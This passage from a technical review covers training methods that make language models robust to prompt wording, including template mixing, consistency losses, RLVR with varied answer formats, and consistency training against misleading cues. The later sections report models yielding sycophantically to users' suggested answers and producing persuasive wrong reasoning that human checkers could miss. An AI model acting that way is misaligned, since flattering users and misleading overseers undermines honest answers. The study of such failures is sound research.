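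| Training | Llama3.2-1B, validation | Llama3.2-1B, test | Llama3.1-8B, validation | Llama3.1-8B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| One template per batch | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| All templates together | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on the validation data for both Llama models, so the penalty worked there. It lost that lead on the test data, where it was the least consistent method on Llama3.2-1B. On the Qwen models, it didn't have the lowest divergence even on the validation data.

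In the other rows, simply mixing templates cut Llama3.2-1B's divergence on familiar templates to about a third or less of the single-template figure, but on new tasks the single-template model was the most consistent. Llama3.1-8B kept some of the benefit. Putting all templates together cut its divergence by 78% on validation data and by 32% on test data.

The penalty compares outputs only across the templates used in training, about five per dataset. A model could satisfy it by learning, separately for each dataset, that those few wordings call for the same reply, or by learning to identify the task in any prompt and ignore the wording. Both would produce the same low loss, so we can't tell from the loss which one the model has learned.

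Low divergence isn't always a sign of good behaviour. Llama3.2-1B trained on a single template had the lowest test divergence but also the lowest test scores. When Sadrieh compared methods on validation data, those with lower divergence also had steadier scores on individual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On test data the correlation was only 0.13.

### A contrast in the wrong place

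The matching measure for CoIN is the average cosine similarity between hidden states for the same question under different templates, minus the average for different questions. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured it at the end of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and at the end of the prompt. The table gives the results on the test tasks, along with the highest score among the other trained methods.

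| Model | End of answer: CoIN | End of answer: best other | End of prompt: CoIN | End of prompt: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

CoIN separates questions very strongly at the end of the answer, but at the end of the prompt it is at most 0.03 ahead on the Qwen models and behind on the Llama models.

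Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that both objectives improve in training but fail to generalise. That is accurate for PPCL on the Llama models, but CoIN's separation at the end of the answer did carry over to new tasks, falling only from 0.791 on Llama3.2-1B's validation data to 0.779 on its test data. The separation did not extend to the position that matters when the model has to write the answer itself.

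A plausible reason is that a hidden state could satisfy CoIN's objective by recording little beyond the answer, regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt. During training, the text already contains the correct answer when the loss applies, and CoIN's look-alikes always have a different answer from the original entry. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt. This raised the separation there from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on the two small models. But average Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points out of 100 for Llama3.2-1B and by 4.4 for Qwen3-0.6B, and scores on individual questions were no steadier across templates. In this experiment, the separation carried over to new tasks at the end of the prompt, but the answers were no more robust. Hidden states that don't vary with the template may accompany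 steady answers without causing them.

CoIN also did worse here than in the tests by Yan and colleagues, which used familiar tasks. This may be because CoIN teaches a model to read instructions less closely. On the small models, its average score was 0.01 to 0.03 below those of the plain multi-template schedules, which fits that explanation. But it wouldn't explain why CoIN had the highest average of any method on Qwen3-8B.

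### Templates that pull in different directions

Each prompt in a batch yields a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to answer that prompt better. Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template while training the two Llama models on all templates together. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 64% in Llama3.1-8B, at least one template's gradient would raise the value while another's would lower it. They argue that these conflicts hamper learning when all templates share a batch, and that using one template per batch avoids them.

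The gradients also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.54, so they agreed more than they disagreed. Gradients can conflict on some parameters and still agree overall. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) conflict on one of their two parameters, but their cosine similarity is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Their average, (2, 0), has a length of 2, compared with about 2.24 for each gradient, so averaging loses 11% of the magnitude. In the Llama models, averaging lost 18 to 20%.

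The 57 to 64% sounds dramatic, but it is roughly what that cosine would lead one to expect. As a rough benchmark, suppose that the gradients on each parameter follow normal distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of one half between any two templates. The chance that *T* templates all agree in sign is then

$$P(\text{same sign}) = \frac{2}{T+1}$$

With five templates, all five would agree on one third of parameters, so about 67% would have a conflict. The figure is high even when each pair of templates is fairly well aligned, because any disagreement among them counts as a conflict. Sadrieh and Štefánik also give no figure for different questions in the same template. Those gradients must conflict too, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the conflict comes from the wording.

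In Llama3.1-8B, the conflict affected about 80% of parameters in the first layer and 55 to 57% in the last. This fits the idea that early layers process the exact words of the prompt and later ones process something closer to its meaning.

These results don't rule out a shared solution that works under every template, and may even suggest that one exists. If every pair of gradients has a positive cosine, a small enough step along their average improves the model under all the templates. Even the least aligned pair had a cosine of 0.29 on average, so such steps were usually available. But we can't tell from the gradients where many such steps would lead, or whether the resulting model would also work under a template whose gradient wasn't in the average.

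Conflict between templates is also a weak explanation for the batching results. Using one template per batch only moves the conflict from within an update to between successive updates, and a later batch can undo part of what the model learned from an earlier one. Batches with all templates together also contain fewer distinct questions, which could hurt learning even without any conflict. On the worst template, these mixed batches did slightly better than one template per batch on most models.

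An experiment in Sadrieh's thesis is a better test because it removes the conflict between templates. His method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest fifth of each template's gradient, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the templates with that sign. If three templates push a parameter by 3, 2 and −1, an ordinary average gives 1.33 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. On the two small models, it roughly halved the variance across templates in scores on individual questions, so conflict probably contributes to instability. It did little to improve scores on the worst template. On the 8-billion-parameter models the advantage disappeared, although the conflict in Llama3.1-8B was just as strong. Sadrieh thinks the likely reason is that LoRA's small added matrices don't share a common set of coordinates, so comparing signs parameter by parameter makes less sense.

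He also looked at six COPA questions on which the shuffled model's answers varied most. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, and one of those four answers was wrong.

### What changed at once

The design's main weakness is that the test changes the task and the templates together. When PPCL's consistency does not carry over to the test data, the cause could be the new wording, the new task, or both.

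| | Training templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Validation data | Not tested separately |
| New tasks | Not tested | Test data |

The gap at the top right matters most, and holding back one template from each training dataset would have filled it. Hejabi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues ran that kind of test with other methods, and most of the gains carried over to the held-back templates. Their results make the change of task a likely cause, but they don't confirm it for PPCL.

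Sadrieh concluded that much of the advantage of training on varied templates comes from having trained on the templates used in evaluation. The advantage over a single template was larger on validation data, where the multi-template models had trained on every template, than on test data, where all the models faced new ones. More templates still helped on new tasks. As he increased the number from one to about six for the small models, average and worst-template scores generally rose, though Llama3.2-1B did better with two than with three, apparently because the third was a poor template. Choosing one good template was not a substitute for using several, and the best single template for one model was the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

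The comparison may also be unfair to PPCL and CoIN. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each, but they set the weight of PPCL's penalty using only the two small models and took CoIN's settings unchanged from Yan and colleagues. They argue that too little tuning can't be the whole explanation, because both methods' added loss terms visibly changed the quantities they target. This shows that the weights weren't too small, but they may have been too large, and a strong push towards the wrong target can reduce accuracy. On Qwen3-0.6B, PPCL's results were stable for weights from 0.1 to 10 and collapsed at 100, which is some reassurance about PPCL's weight but not about CoIN's.

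Both methods also need templates that share the same expected answer, so the researchers trained them without ten of the 48 datasets. Training the shuffled schedule on the same reduced data hardly changed its average scores.

PPCL and CoIN each represent a class of methods here, and others in the same class, such as Flip-Flop, might transfer better. Some approaches fall outside all three classes. For example, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, changed the weights of the prompt and response words in the ordinary loss, which usually ignores the prompt. They report that moderate weight on the response also made models more robust to minor changes in the prompt.

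## Reinforcement learning with one answer format or several

The methods compared so far train a model to reproduce the text of a target answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The prompt also specifies a format, such as a box around the final number, so that the program can find the answer. The model therefore learns a format along with the task, and it might not follow a request for a different one.

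*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on RLVR has concentrated on average performance and sample efficiency and has paid little attention to systematic changes in the prompt. *RLPR* (2025) compared two ways of computing the reward, each with three training templates. Its own reward, which is based on probabilities instead of fixed rules, worked about equally well with all three. VeriFree, a rival method, lost 8.0 points partway through training with one of them, the template its own developers had used. This shows that the choice of training template can matter, but not whether the effects of training carry over to new templates.

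Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that training on some answer formats can't determine what a model does on others. They also propose a training method and test it on models that answer questions about images.

### Two models that training can't tell apart

Suppose every training prompt has an instruction to box the answer. Model A always boxes its answer, regardless of the instructions. Model B follows the format instructions in the prompt. Both answer every question correctly, so their training outputs are identical and earn full reward.

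Now suppose that 30% of test prompts ask for the answer on a last line beginning "Final answer:". The checker looks there and finds nothing from model A. With rewards from 0 to 1, model B averages 1.0 and model A averages 0.7. In general,

$$\text{reward}(B) - \text{reward}(A) = m\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}),$$

where *m* is the share of test prompts that ask for the unseen format, and the bracket is the range of the reward. Here that is 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. On a scale from −1 to 1 the same models would differ by 0.6. If there are several unseen formats, *m* is their combined share.

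Tang and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because the developer can't tell from the training reward which of the two models they have. The same problem arose in the earlier illustration with vectors, where many readouts fitted the training data equally well but responded differently to everything else.

The proof needs four assumptions. Training covers only some of the formats. At least one format left out of training doesn't overlap with any format included in it, meaning no response could satisfy both. The model is flexible enough to behave like either A or B. The checker gives the highest reward to a correct answer in the requested format and the lowest reward to anything in a format that doesn't overlap with it.

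The assumption about overlap restricts the result most. The construction doesn't apply to typos in the question, or to templates that differ only in wording, such as "Give your result in a box" and "Put your answer in a box", because the required format is the same. Tang and colleagues give a broader version, which treats the training prompts as a vanishingly small part of the space of possible prompts. Infinitely many rules then match the right one on the training prompts and differ from it elsewhere. But that is true of almost any learning problem, including many on which models generalise well.

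Rewarding an answer's content separately from its format doesn't remove the ambiguity. If both models' answers get the same content reward, their total rewards still differ by *m* times the range of the format reward.

None of this means that a trained model will fail on a new format. Models A and B solve the training problem equally well, and Tang and colleagues say explicitly that their result concerns the objective, not what any particular algorithm learns. A pretrained model that already follows formatting instructions starts out close to model B. Training on boxed prompts doesn't directly push the model toward model A, because both earn full reward, but it doesn't keep the model close to B either. Tang and colleagues add that if training prefers the simplest rule that fits, the model will learn a shortcut that is simpler than the right rule. "Always use a box" sounds simpler, but a model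 that already follows instructions would have to unlearn something to adopt it.

### How far the reward can move

A companion result limits the damage. It uses the total variation distance η between two distributions over templates, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares they give to each template. For any model,

$$\big|\,\text{reward on test templates} - \text{reward on training templates}\,\big| \le \eta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

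Suppose training uses five templates equally, at 20% each, and the test uses each of them 14% of the time and a new template the remaining 30%. The absolute differences add up to 5 × 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.60, and η is half of that, 0.30. With rewards from 0 to 1, the model's average reward can therefore change by at most 0.30 between training and test. A model that scores 1 on the five trained templates and 0 on the new one reaches this limit, because its average falls from 1 to 0.70.

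The bound assumes only that the reward has a minimum and a maximum. It limits how much the reward can change but doesn't guarantee a high reward, since a model that is always wrong scores zero on both sets of templates. If every test template is new, η is 1 and the bound allows the reward to fall from the top of its range to the bottom. A developer can make η small only by knowing which templates users will send, in which case it makes sense to train on them.

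Tang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a model's average reward can differ between two trained templates. If the average KL divergence between its answers under the two templates is ε, the difference is at most √(ε/2) times the reward range, so an ε of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.1 times the range. Like the general consistency objective, this limit covers only the edits in the training pool.

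### Prompt-Invariant RLVR

The proposed method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in these experiments. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and raises the probability of answers that scored above it.

An ordinary checker gives a reward of 1 when both the format and the answer are right and 0 otherwise, so a right answer in the wrong place gets the same reward as a wrong one. PIRL instead uses three reward levels and adds a bonus of 0.01 times a score between 0 and 1 from a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 below are invented.

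| Answer | Ordinary reward | PIRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in the requested format (score 0.9) | 1 | 1.009 |
| Wrong, in the requested format (score 0.1) | 0 | 0.001 |
| Right, in another format (score 0.9) | 0 | −0.991 |
| Wrong, in another format (score 0.1) | 0 | −0.999 |

PIRL rescales the main reward and the bonus separately before combining them, so that the bonus still affects the total. Following the requested format remains the strictest requirement, because a right answer in the wrong format ranks below a wrong answer in the requested format.

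Tang and colleagues calculate how much an ordinary checker blurs the signal. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be the share of answers in the right format and *p*<sub>c</sub> the share with the right content, and assume the two are independent. The share of the variation in reward that reflects content is then

$$\frac{1 - p_c}{1 - p_f\,p_c}.$$

If half the answers are right and 20% are in the requested format, the share is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If 90% are in the requested format, it is 91%. So the problem is serious mainly for models that often get the format wrong. The models in these experiments had already learned to follow instructions, so they probably used the requested format most of the time, which would leave the new reward little to fix.

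The remaining changes are to the prompt. For each question, PIRL draws one of five templates. It then searches for a small shift to the instruction's embeddings, the vectors that the model converts tokens into before processing them. The search takes four steps towards lower reward, and the shift can't exceed 10% of the typical length of an instruction embedding. The model then trains on the shifted prompt, with a KL penalty for predicting different tokens than it would on the unshifted one. The search increases training time by about 25%.

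PIRL's adversarial search works much like the worst-case shifts of hidden states in *Same Question, Different Words*, except that it shifts only the instruction. The image, the question and the format that the checker expects stay fixed, so the search never requires a new answer format. It might help with reworded instructions, but it can't provide the information missing from the proof, which would have to come from the five templates.

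### Results on reworded templates

Tang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 15,616 exam questions with images, and trained further copies on medical images and scanned documents. In the stress test, they replaced the training template with one drawn from a pool of up to 15 that ask for the same thing. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in per cent on MathVista, 1,000 visual maths problems, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the change averaged over the study's seven test sets.

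| Training | Training template | Reworded templates | Change | Average change, seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 69.6 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, one template | 70.1 | 65.7 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| GRPO, five templates | 70.0 | 69.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| PIRL | 68.6 | 68.9 | +0.3 | about 0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model was already steady across differently worded templates, and training on one template made it sensitive to the wording. Its accuracy rose by 1.7 points on that template but fell 3.9 points below the untrained model's on reworded ones. Training on five templates prevented most of this drop.

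The one-template model still behaved very differently from model A. It lost about 6% of its accuracy, whereas a model that always used its old format would have lost nearly all of its accuracy on any template that asked for a different one. Either most of the reworded templates kept the familiar format, or the model usually used the new format when asked.

PIRL's score changed by +0.3 and five-template GRPO's by −0.7, but PIRL started lower. On the reworded templates PIRL scored 68.9, slightly below five-template GRPO and below the model with no further training. Liu and colleagues' code models had the same problem, in that a model could look robust because its score on unedited prompts had fallen. The changes for PIRL and five-template GRPO differ by 1.0 point, and Tang and colleagues treat differences of less than about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

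PIRL did better on the other two exam sets. With reworded templates, it scored 55.7 on the exam questions most like its training data, and five-template GRPO scored 54.0. On olympiad physics, PIRL scored 10.7 and five-template GRPO scored 7.6, a difference of about 14 of the set's 451 questions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average change over the seven test sets was −0.5 for PIRL and −0.9 for five-template GRPO. On one medical set, PIRL fell by 2.7 points and five-template GRPO by 1.3.

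### How many of the templates were new

Tang and colleagues don't list the stress-test templates or say whether these include the five used in training. They also don't say how many of the templates require a different answer format, which is the case their proof covers.

When the pool holds 15 templates, at least ten must be new to a model trained on five. If the other five were familiar and caused no drop, the model's 0.7 drop on MathVista would correspond to a drop of about 1.05 on the new ones, still much smaller than the one-template model's 4.4. So the test seems to show transfer to held-out wordings. But the pool size varied from 1 to 15, and a pool of five or fewer could have contained only familiar templates.

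The coverage bound doesn't explain the result. If the test drew evenly on 15 templates that included the five from training, η would be two-thirds, so the bound would allow a drop of 67 points. With no overlap, it would allow any drop. The robustness must come from something the bound doesn't describe, most likely the instruction-following ability the model had before training.

Tang and colleagues also varied the number of test templates. One-template GRPO fell from 49.5% with one test template to 47.7% with five or more, while five-template GRPO stayed at 49.5%. This sweep adds little evidence of transfer because its scores don't match the main results, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The sweep puts five-template GRPO at 32.3% on exam questions from outside the training distribution, but the main results include only one such set, on which the two models score 7.8% and 21.5%. Without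 this discrepancy, steady scores beyond five templates would be good evidence of transfer, since any pool that large must contain unfamiliar templates.

### What adds to template variety

To see which parts of PIRL matter, Tang and colleagues trained one version without the five templates, one without the adversarial shifts, and one with ordinary GRPO, which has neither of these nor the three-level reward. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the three exam sets. Their ablation has no run with the five templates alone, so the table's row for that version averages the main results for five-template GRPO.

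| Five templates | Three-level reward | Adversarial shifts | Training template | Reworded templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 44.2 | 41.9 | −2.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 44.2 | 43.6 | −0.6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44.3 | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 44.5 | 45.1 | +0.6 |

Training on five templates gains 1.7 of the 2.9 points between ordinary GRPO and full PIRL. The new reward and the adversarial shifts each add another 0.6. These gains vary by about 0.5 points between training runs, so the difference between full PIRL and the version without adversarial shifts is within noise. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation doesn't show that either addition is necessary once the templates vary. Sadrieh and Štefánik similarly found that the consistency terms in PPCL and CoIN seldom improved on mixing templates.

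The run without template variety is better evidence about transfer because that model trained on only one template. Its steadiness on reworded templates must therefore come from the new reward, the shifted embeddings or both. It lost 0.9 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary GRPO. That improvement of 1.4 points is nearly as large as the one from five templates, but falls just short of the 1.5-point threshold. If it held up, it would suggest that training against small numerical shifts protects a model against rewording, even though the shifts needn't correspond to any words. Tang and colleagues didn't run the shifts without the new reward, so their effects can't be separated.

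Tang and colleagues tested whether protection carries over from text to images by training versions of PIRL with shifts to the instruction, the image or both. Shifting the instruction alone protected against reworded prompts almost as well as shifting both, but protection against altered images required training on shifted images. This is a fairly clear case of training on one kind of variation failing to protect against another that affects a different part of the input.

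### Rewording a task and altering it

Tang and colleagues also ran a harsher test that changes the question and the image in many ways. The text changes include paraphrasing, adding irrelevant sentences, shuffling the options, adding options, including "None of the above" as an answer, and turning multiple-choice questions into open ones or the reverse. The image changes include cropping, rotation, added noise and inverted colours. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original test sets and after these changes. DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, and VQA-RAD questions about medical scans.

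| Training | MathVista | DocVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 → 21.4 | 66.8 → 46.1 | 64.7 → 66.1 |
| GRPO, one template | 70.1 → 21.6 | 69.1 → 46.3 | 73.5 → 61.4 |
| GRPO, five templates | 70.0 → 21.3 | 68.9 → 47.7 | 71.0 → 61.9 |
| PIRL | 68.6 → 21.4 | 69.5 → 49.0 | 72.6 → 65.3 |

On MathVista, every model lost between 47 and 49 points, and their final scores were within 0.3 points of each other. Qwen3-VL-8B lost as much. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to converting multiple-choice questions into open ones, which they distinguish from paraphrasing.

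Suppose a problem shows a triangle and asks for its largest angle, with the options 35°, 60°, 95° and 170°. A model that sees the angle is slightly more than a right angle will choose 95° without calculating. If the options are removed, it has to work out the exact value. This change fits the usual definition of a perturbation because the correct answer is still 95°, but it removes information that made the problem easier. A lower score is therefore reasonable, and penalizing the model for answering the two versions differently would train it towards the wrong behaviour.

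On MathVista and DocVQA, the untrained model lost about as much as the trained models, so most of the drop reflects the altered tasks being harder rather than a weakness that training introduced. Every model lost 20 to 23 points on DocVQA, which Tang and colleagues attribute to changes in document layout.

VQA-RAD shows the opposite pattern. The changes didn't lower the untrained model's accuracy, but they lowered one-template GRPO's by 12.1 points, five-template GRPO's by 9.1 and PIRL's by 7.3. Medical training had raised accuracy on the original questions by 6 to 9 points, but after the changes all three trained models scored below the untrained one, with PIRL closest at 0.8 points behind. With Qwen3-VL-8B, PIRL stayed 2.2 points ahead of the untrained model, while both GRPO versions fell behind it.

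One likely reason is that training mostly taught the models to choose among answers they could already produce. Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight attempts at each original VQA-RAD question and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded. The untrained model reached 77.0%, one-template GRPO 75.7% and PIRL 77.4%, so training hardly changed how many questions the model could answer within eight attempts. Getting better at choosing the right answer on the first attempt may depend more on the form of the question than new knowledge would.

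PIRL lost an average of 12.9 points across the seven test sets, compared with 13.5 for five-template GRPO, 14.8 for one-template GRPO and 11.4 for the untrained model. PIRL had the smallest drop of the trained models, as Tang and colleagues claim. But about three-quarters of its total loss came from MathVista and DocVQA, where the test mostly measures how much harder the questions became. The published scores average over all the kinds of change, so they can't show whether training on five templates helped with, for example, shuffled options or irrelevant sentences. Tang and colleagues describe the test as a broad check of robustness, not a clean measure of invariance.

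## Training against a suggested answer and testing on eight other misleading cues

A user who writes "I think it's nitrogen, but I'm not sure" pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, which a typo or a new template doesn't do. Models often give way to such hints, which researchers call sycophancy. The standard training method against it is bias-augmented consistency training, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) credits to Chua and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024. Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, against one misleading cue and tested it on eight others, with a fine-tuning control. Later tests of held-out families in language models followed this design.

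### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice question with no cue, asked it to reason step by step, and kept the whole response. They then added a suggestion to the same question, such as "I think the answer is (C) but I'm curious to hear what you think", with the letter chosen at random. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to give the response it had given to the clean question. If *x*₀ is the clean prompt, *y* is the original model's response to it and *x* is the prompt with the suggestion, the loss is

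$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives response *y* to prompt *x*. In the photosynthesis example, *y* might explain that plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen, and then choose B. Training raises the probability of every word of that explanation when the user has suggested nitrogen. The explanation never mentions the user's opinion, because the clean prompt didn't contain one.

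GPT-3.5 got only 62.9% of the clean test questions right, so copying its own responses can fairly often make it repeat a wrong answer. Africa and Mani warn about this risk.

Half of the training data were ordinary instruction-following examples. The control was trained on GPT-3.5's own responses to questions without any suggested answers. The researchers averaged results over eight fine-tuning runs and tested on different question sets from those used in training. Because both the cue and the task change, this is a test of distant transfer, though all of the training tasks and most of the test were multiple-choice.

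The training cue and the eight held-out cues work as follows.

| Cue | What pushes the model towards an answer |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user says which option they think is right |
| Wrong label | The examples before the question include the same question with a wrong answer marked |
| "Are you sure?" | The model answers correctly and the user replies that they don't think it's right |
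| Black squares | A black square marks the right option in the examples and a wrong option in the real question |
| Irrelevant fact | The prompt adds trivia about a wrong option, such as the place of its first letter in the alphabet |
| Hindsight | The model judges whether a bet was worth taking, after examples in which good bets always happened to win |
| Planted answer | The conversation shows the model already choosing a wrong option, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning |
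| Wrong argument | The prompt includes someone's reasoning in favour of a wrong option |
| Option position | The model picks the better of two texts, and the test swaps their order |

Several of these prompts warn the model about the cue. The wrong-label prompt tells it to ignore incorrect labels, and the planted-answer prompt tells it not to anchor on its previous response.

### The results, with ordinary fine-tuning subtracted

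GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong option on 35.5% of questions when the user suggested it and on 12.5% when nobody did, so its biased reasoning rate was 23.0 percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and option position, the researchers assumed that an unbiased model would never change its answer, so they subtracted nothing.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | Trained against suggested answers | Trained ÷ GPT-3.5 | Trained ÷ control |
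|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Wrong label | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| "Are you sure?" | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Black squares | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant fact | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Hindsight | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Planted answer | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
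| Wrong argument | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Option position | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 42.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The published table of raw rates swaps the rows for the wrong argument and the irrelevant fact. As printed, it has GPT-3.5 picking a wrong option 79% of the time under the irrelevant fact while answering 51% of the same questions correctly, which is impossible. The order used here fits both the accuracy figures and the ratios quoted elsewhere in the study.

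The study reports a reduction of 86% on the trained cue and 37% on the held-out cues. The held-out average fell by 15.9 points, from 42.5 to 26.6. The control's average fell by 5.1 points without training on any suggestion, so roughly a third of the held-out reduction comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Training against suggestions explains the other 10.8 points, which are 25% of GPT-3.5's original rate, or 29% of the control's.

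The control's share of the improvement varies a lot between cues. With black squares, the control accounts for 17.5 of the 30.5 points gained, so more than half of that gain did not come from learning to resist suggestions. With the wrong argument, the control followed the cue more often than GPT-3.5 had, so comparing with the original model understates the training's effect.

A smaller check supports the finding that the training carried over to other cues. The researchers read 971 responses to MMLU questions without knowing which model had written them, and marked those that argued convincingly for the wrong option the cue pointed to, since a human checker would be most likely to miss these errors. They made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the trained model's.

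### Why some cues improved far more than others

The two held-out cues that improved most are the two most similar to the trained one. In the wrong-label prompt, the model reads the question with a wrong answer attached and then gets the same question again, which is close to a user suggesting that answer. "Are you sure?" also expresses a user's opinion about the answer, although it comes later in the conversation and doesn't name an alternative. A model that had learned to ignore other people's opinions about the answer would resist both.

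Training also reduced the effect of the irrelevant fact a good deal, but GPT-3.5 was only mildly susceptible to it to begin with. The ratio of 0.42 is imprecise because the original rate was only 13.5 points, with a margin of error of several points.

The wrong argument is harder to resist than a suggested answer. A model can ignore "I think it's C" without losing any information about the question, but an argument for C does contain information, and a model that reads it while working out its own answer may copy some of the steps. To resist, the model has to find the flaw in the argument, which training on bare suggestions doesn't teach.

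The ratio of 0.89 makes this transfer look weaker than it was. Compared with the control, training cut the rate for wrong arguments by 12.8 points, about as much as for black squares (13.0) and about twice as much as for the irrelevant fact (6.0). The ratio is high because GPT-3.5 was very susceptible to wrong arguments to begin with. The result was still poor, since the trained model went along with the wrong argument 72% of the time.

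The gain on hindsight is the least certain. The researchers also trained one version with far fewer cue examples and another on direct answers without reasoning, and both did slightly worse on hindsight than the original GPT-3.5.

### Option position

Position was the only cue on which training produced no improvement over the control. The researchers suggested that this is because position adds no text for the model to ignore. A model can learn to skip a suggestion, a fact or an argument because each is a separate piece of the prompt, but two texts always have to appear in some order.

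The results partly support this hypothesis. Added text is clearly not enough for transfer, since the wrong argument and the planted answer are both added text and the model improved little on them. It is harder to judge whether added text is necessary, because the only evidence is the position test, which also differs from the others in its task. In that test, the model compares the quality of two pieces of writing instead of answering an exam question.

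Its measure is ambiguous too. The researchers counted how often the model changed its choice when the two texts swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so 51.2% of the time. A model that guessed on every pair would change its choice about half the time. So would a model that chose the same text in either order for half the pairs and always picked the first text for the rest. Only the second model has a position bias that consistency training could remove. If GPT-3.5 was mostly guessing, the researchers would have seen no improvement on this test, whatever the training had taught.

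No published experiment seems to train a model to ignore option order and then test it on other families of prompt variation, such as typos or hints. There is also little evidence on whether training on other families makes a model ignore option order. Apart from this position test, Tang and colleagues shuffled the options in their harsher test, but they reported a single score that combined the shuffling with many other changes.

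Part of the reason may be that bias-augmented consistency training needs a prompt without the cue to supply the target response, and a multiple-choice question has no version without an answer order. A developer could use one order as the reference, but would then be training the model to copy whatever position bias it had under that order. Rate matching, the method that Imran and colleagues propose, avoids this problem in principle because it can pull the model's behaviour under every order towards the average. Suppose a model chooses carbon dioxide 90% of the time under one order, 60% under another and 30% under a third. Rate matching would push all three towards 60%, making the model consistent but no more accurate on average. Imran and colleagues haven't tested this use, since all their experiments have a clean prompt as the reference.

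### Many wordings of one suggestion

The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the training suggestion, varied its position in the prompt, and included a negative form, in which the user doubts the correct answer. The held-out ratio was 0.63 with this variety, compared with 0.80 with a single phrasing.

The control's ratio was 0.88. Training on a single phrasing brought the held-out average only about 3 points below that, compared with nearly 11 points for training on varied suggestions. Most of the carry-over beyond the effect of ordinary fine-tuning therefore depended on varying the cue. Paraphrasing may not account for all of this, since moving and negating the suggestion could also have helped.

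Variety also helped in Wang and Bansal's reading-comprehension experiment, but their test sentences fell inside the range of the training sentences. Here, variety within one family improved behaviour on other families, probably because a model can handle one fixed sentence by recognising it, whereas 64 versions in different places make it easier to learn something about suggestions in general.

Training on more examples of the same cue helped little. With only about 2,000 cue examples, 2% of a training set of 100,000, the held-out ratio was 0.66, close to the 0.62 to 0.63 of the main experiment. Raising the proportion didn't always help, and the researchers suspected overfitting to the one cue.

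The benefit also carried over when the model was trained on direct answers and tested with step-by-step reasoning, with a held-out ratio of 0.70. Training on reasoning worked better on average, but much of the benefit didn't depend on it.

### Rewording, and instructions that look like mistakes

The researchers also tested whether the trained model had become less sensitive to wording. They had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, using slang, typos, capitals, abbreviations and irrelevant context, and checked that the right answer stayed the same. They then measured the entropy of the model's ten answers to each question, which is 0 when all ten agree and rises as they spread out. For example, seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give an entropy of 1.16 bits.

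| Model | Average entropy across ten rewordings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.01 bits |
| Control | 1.10 bits |
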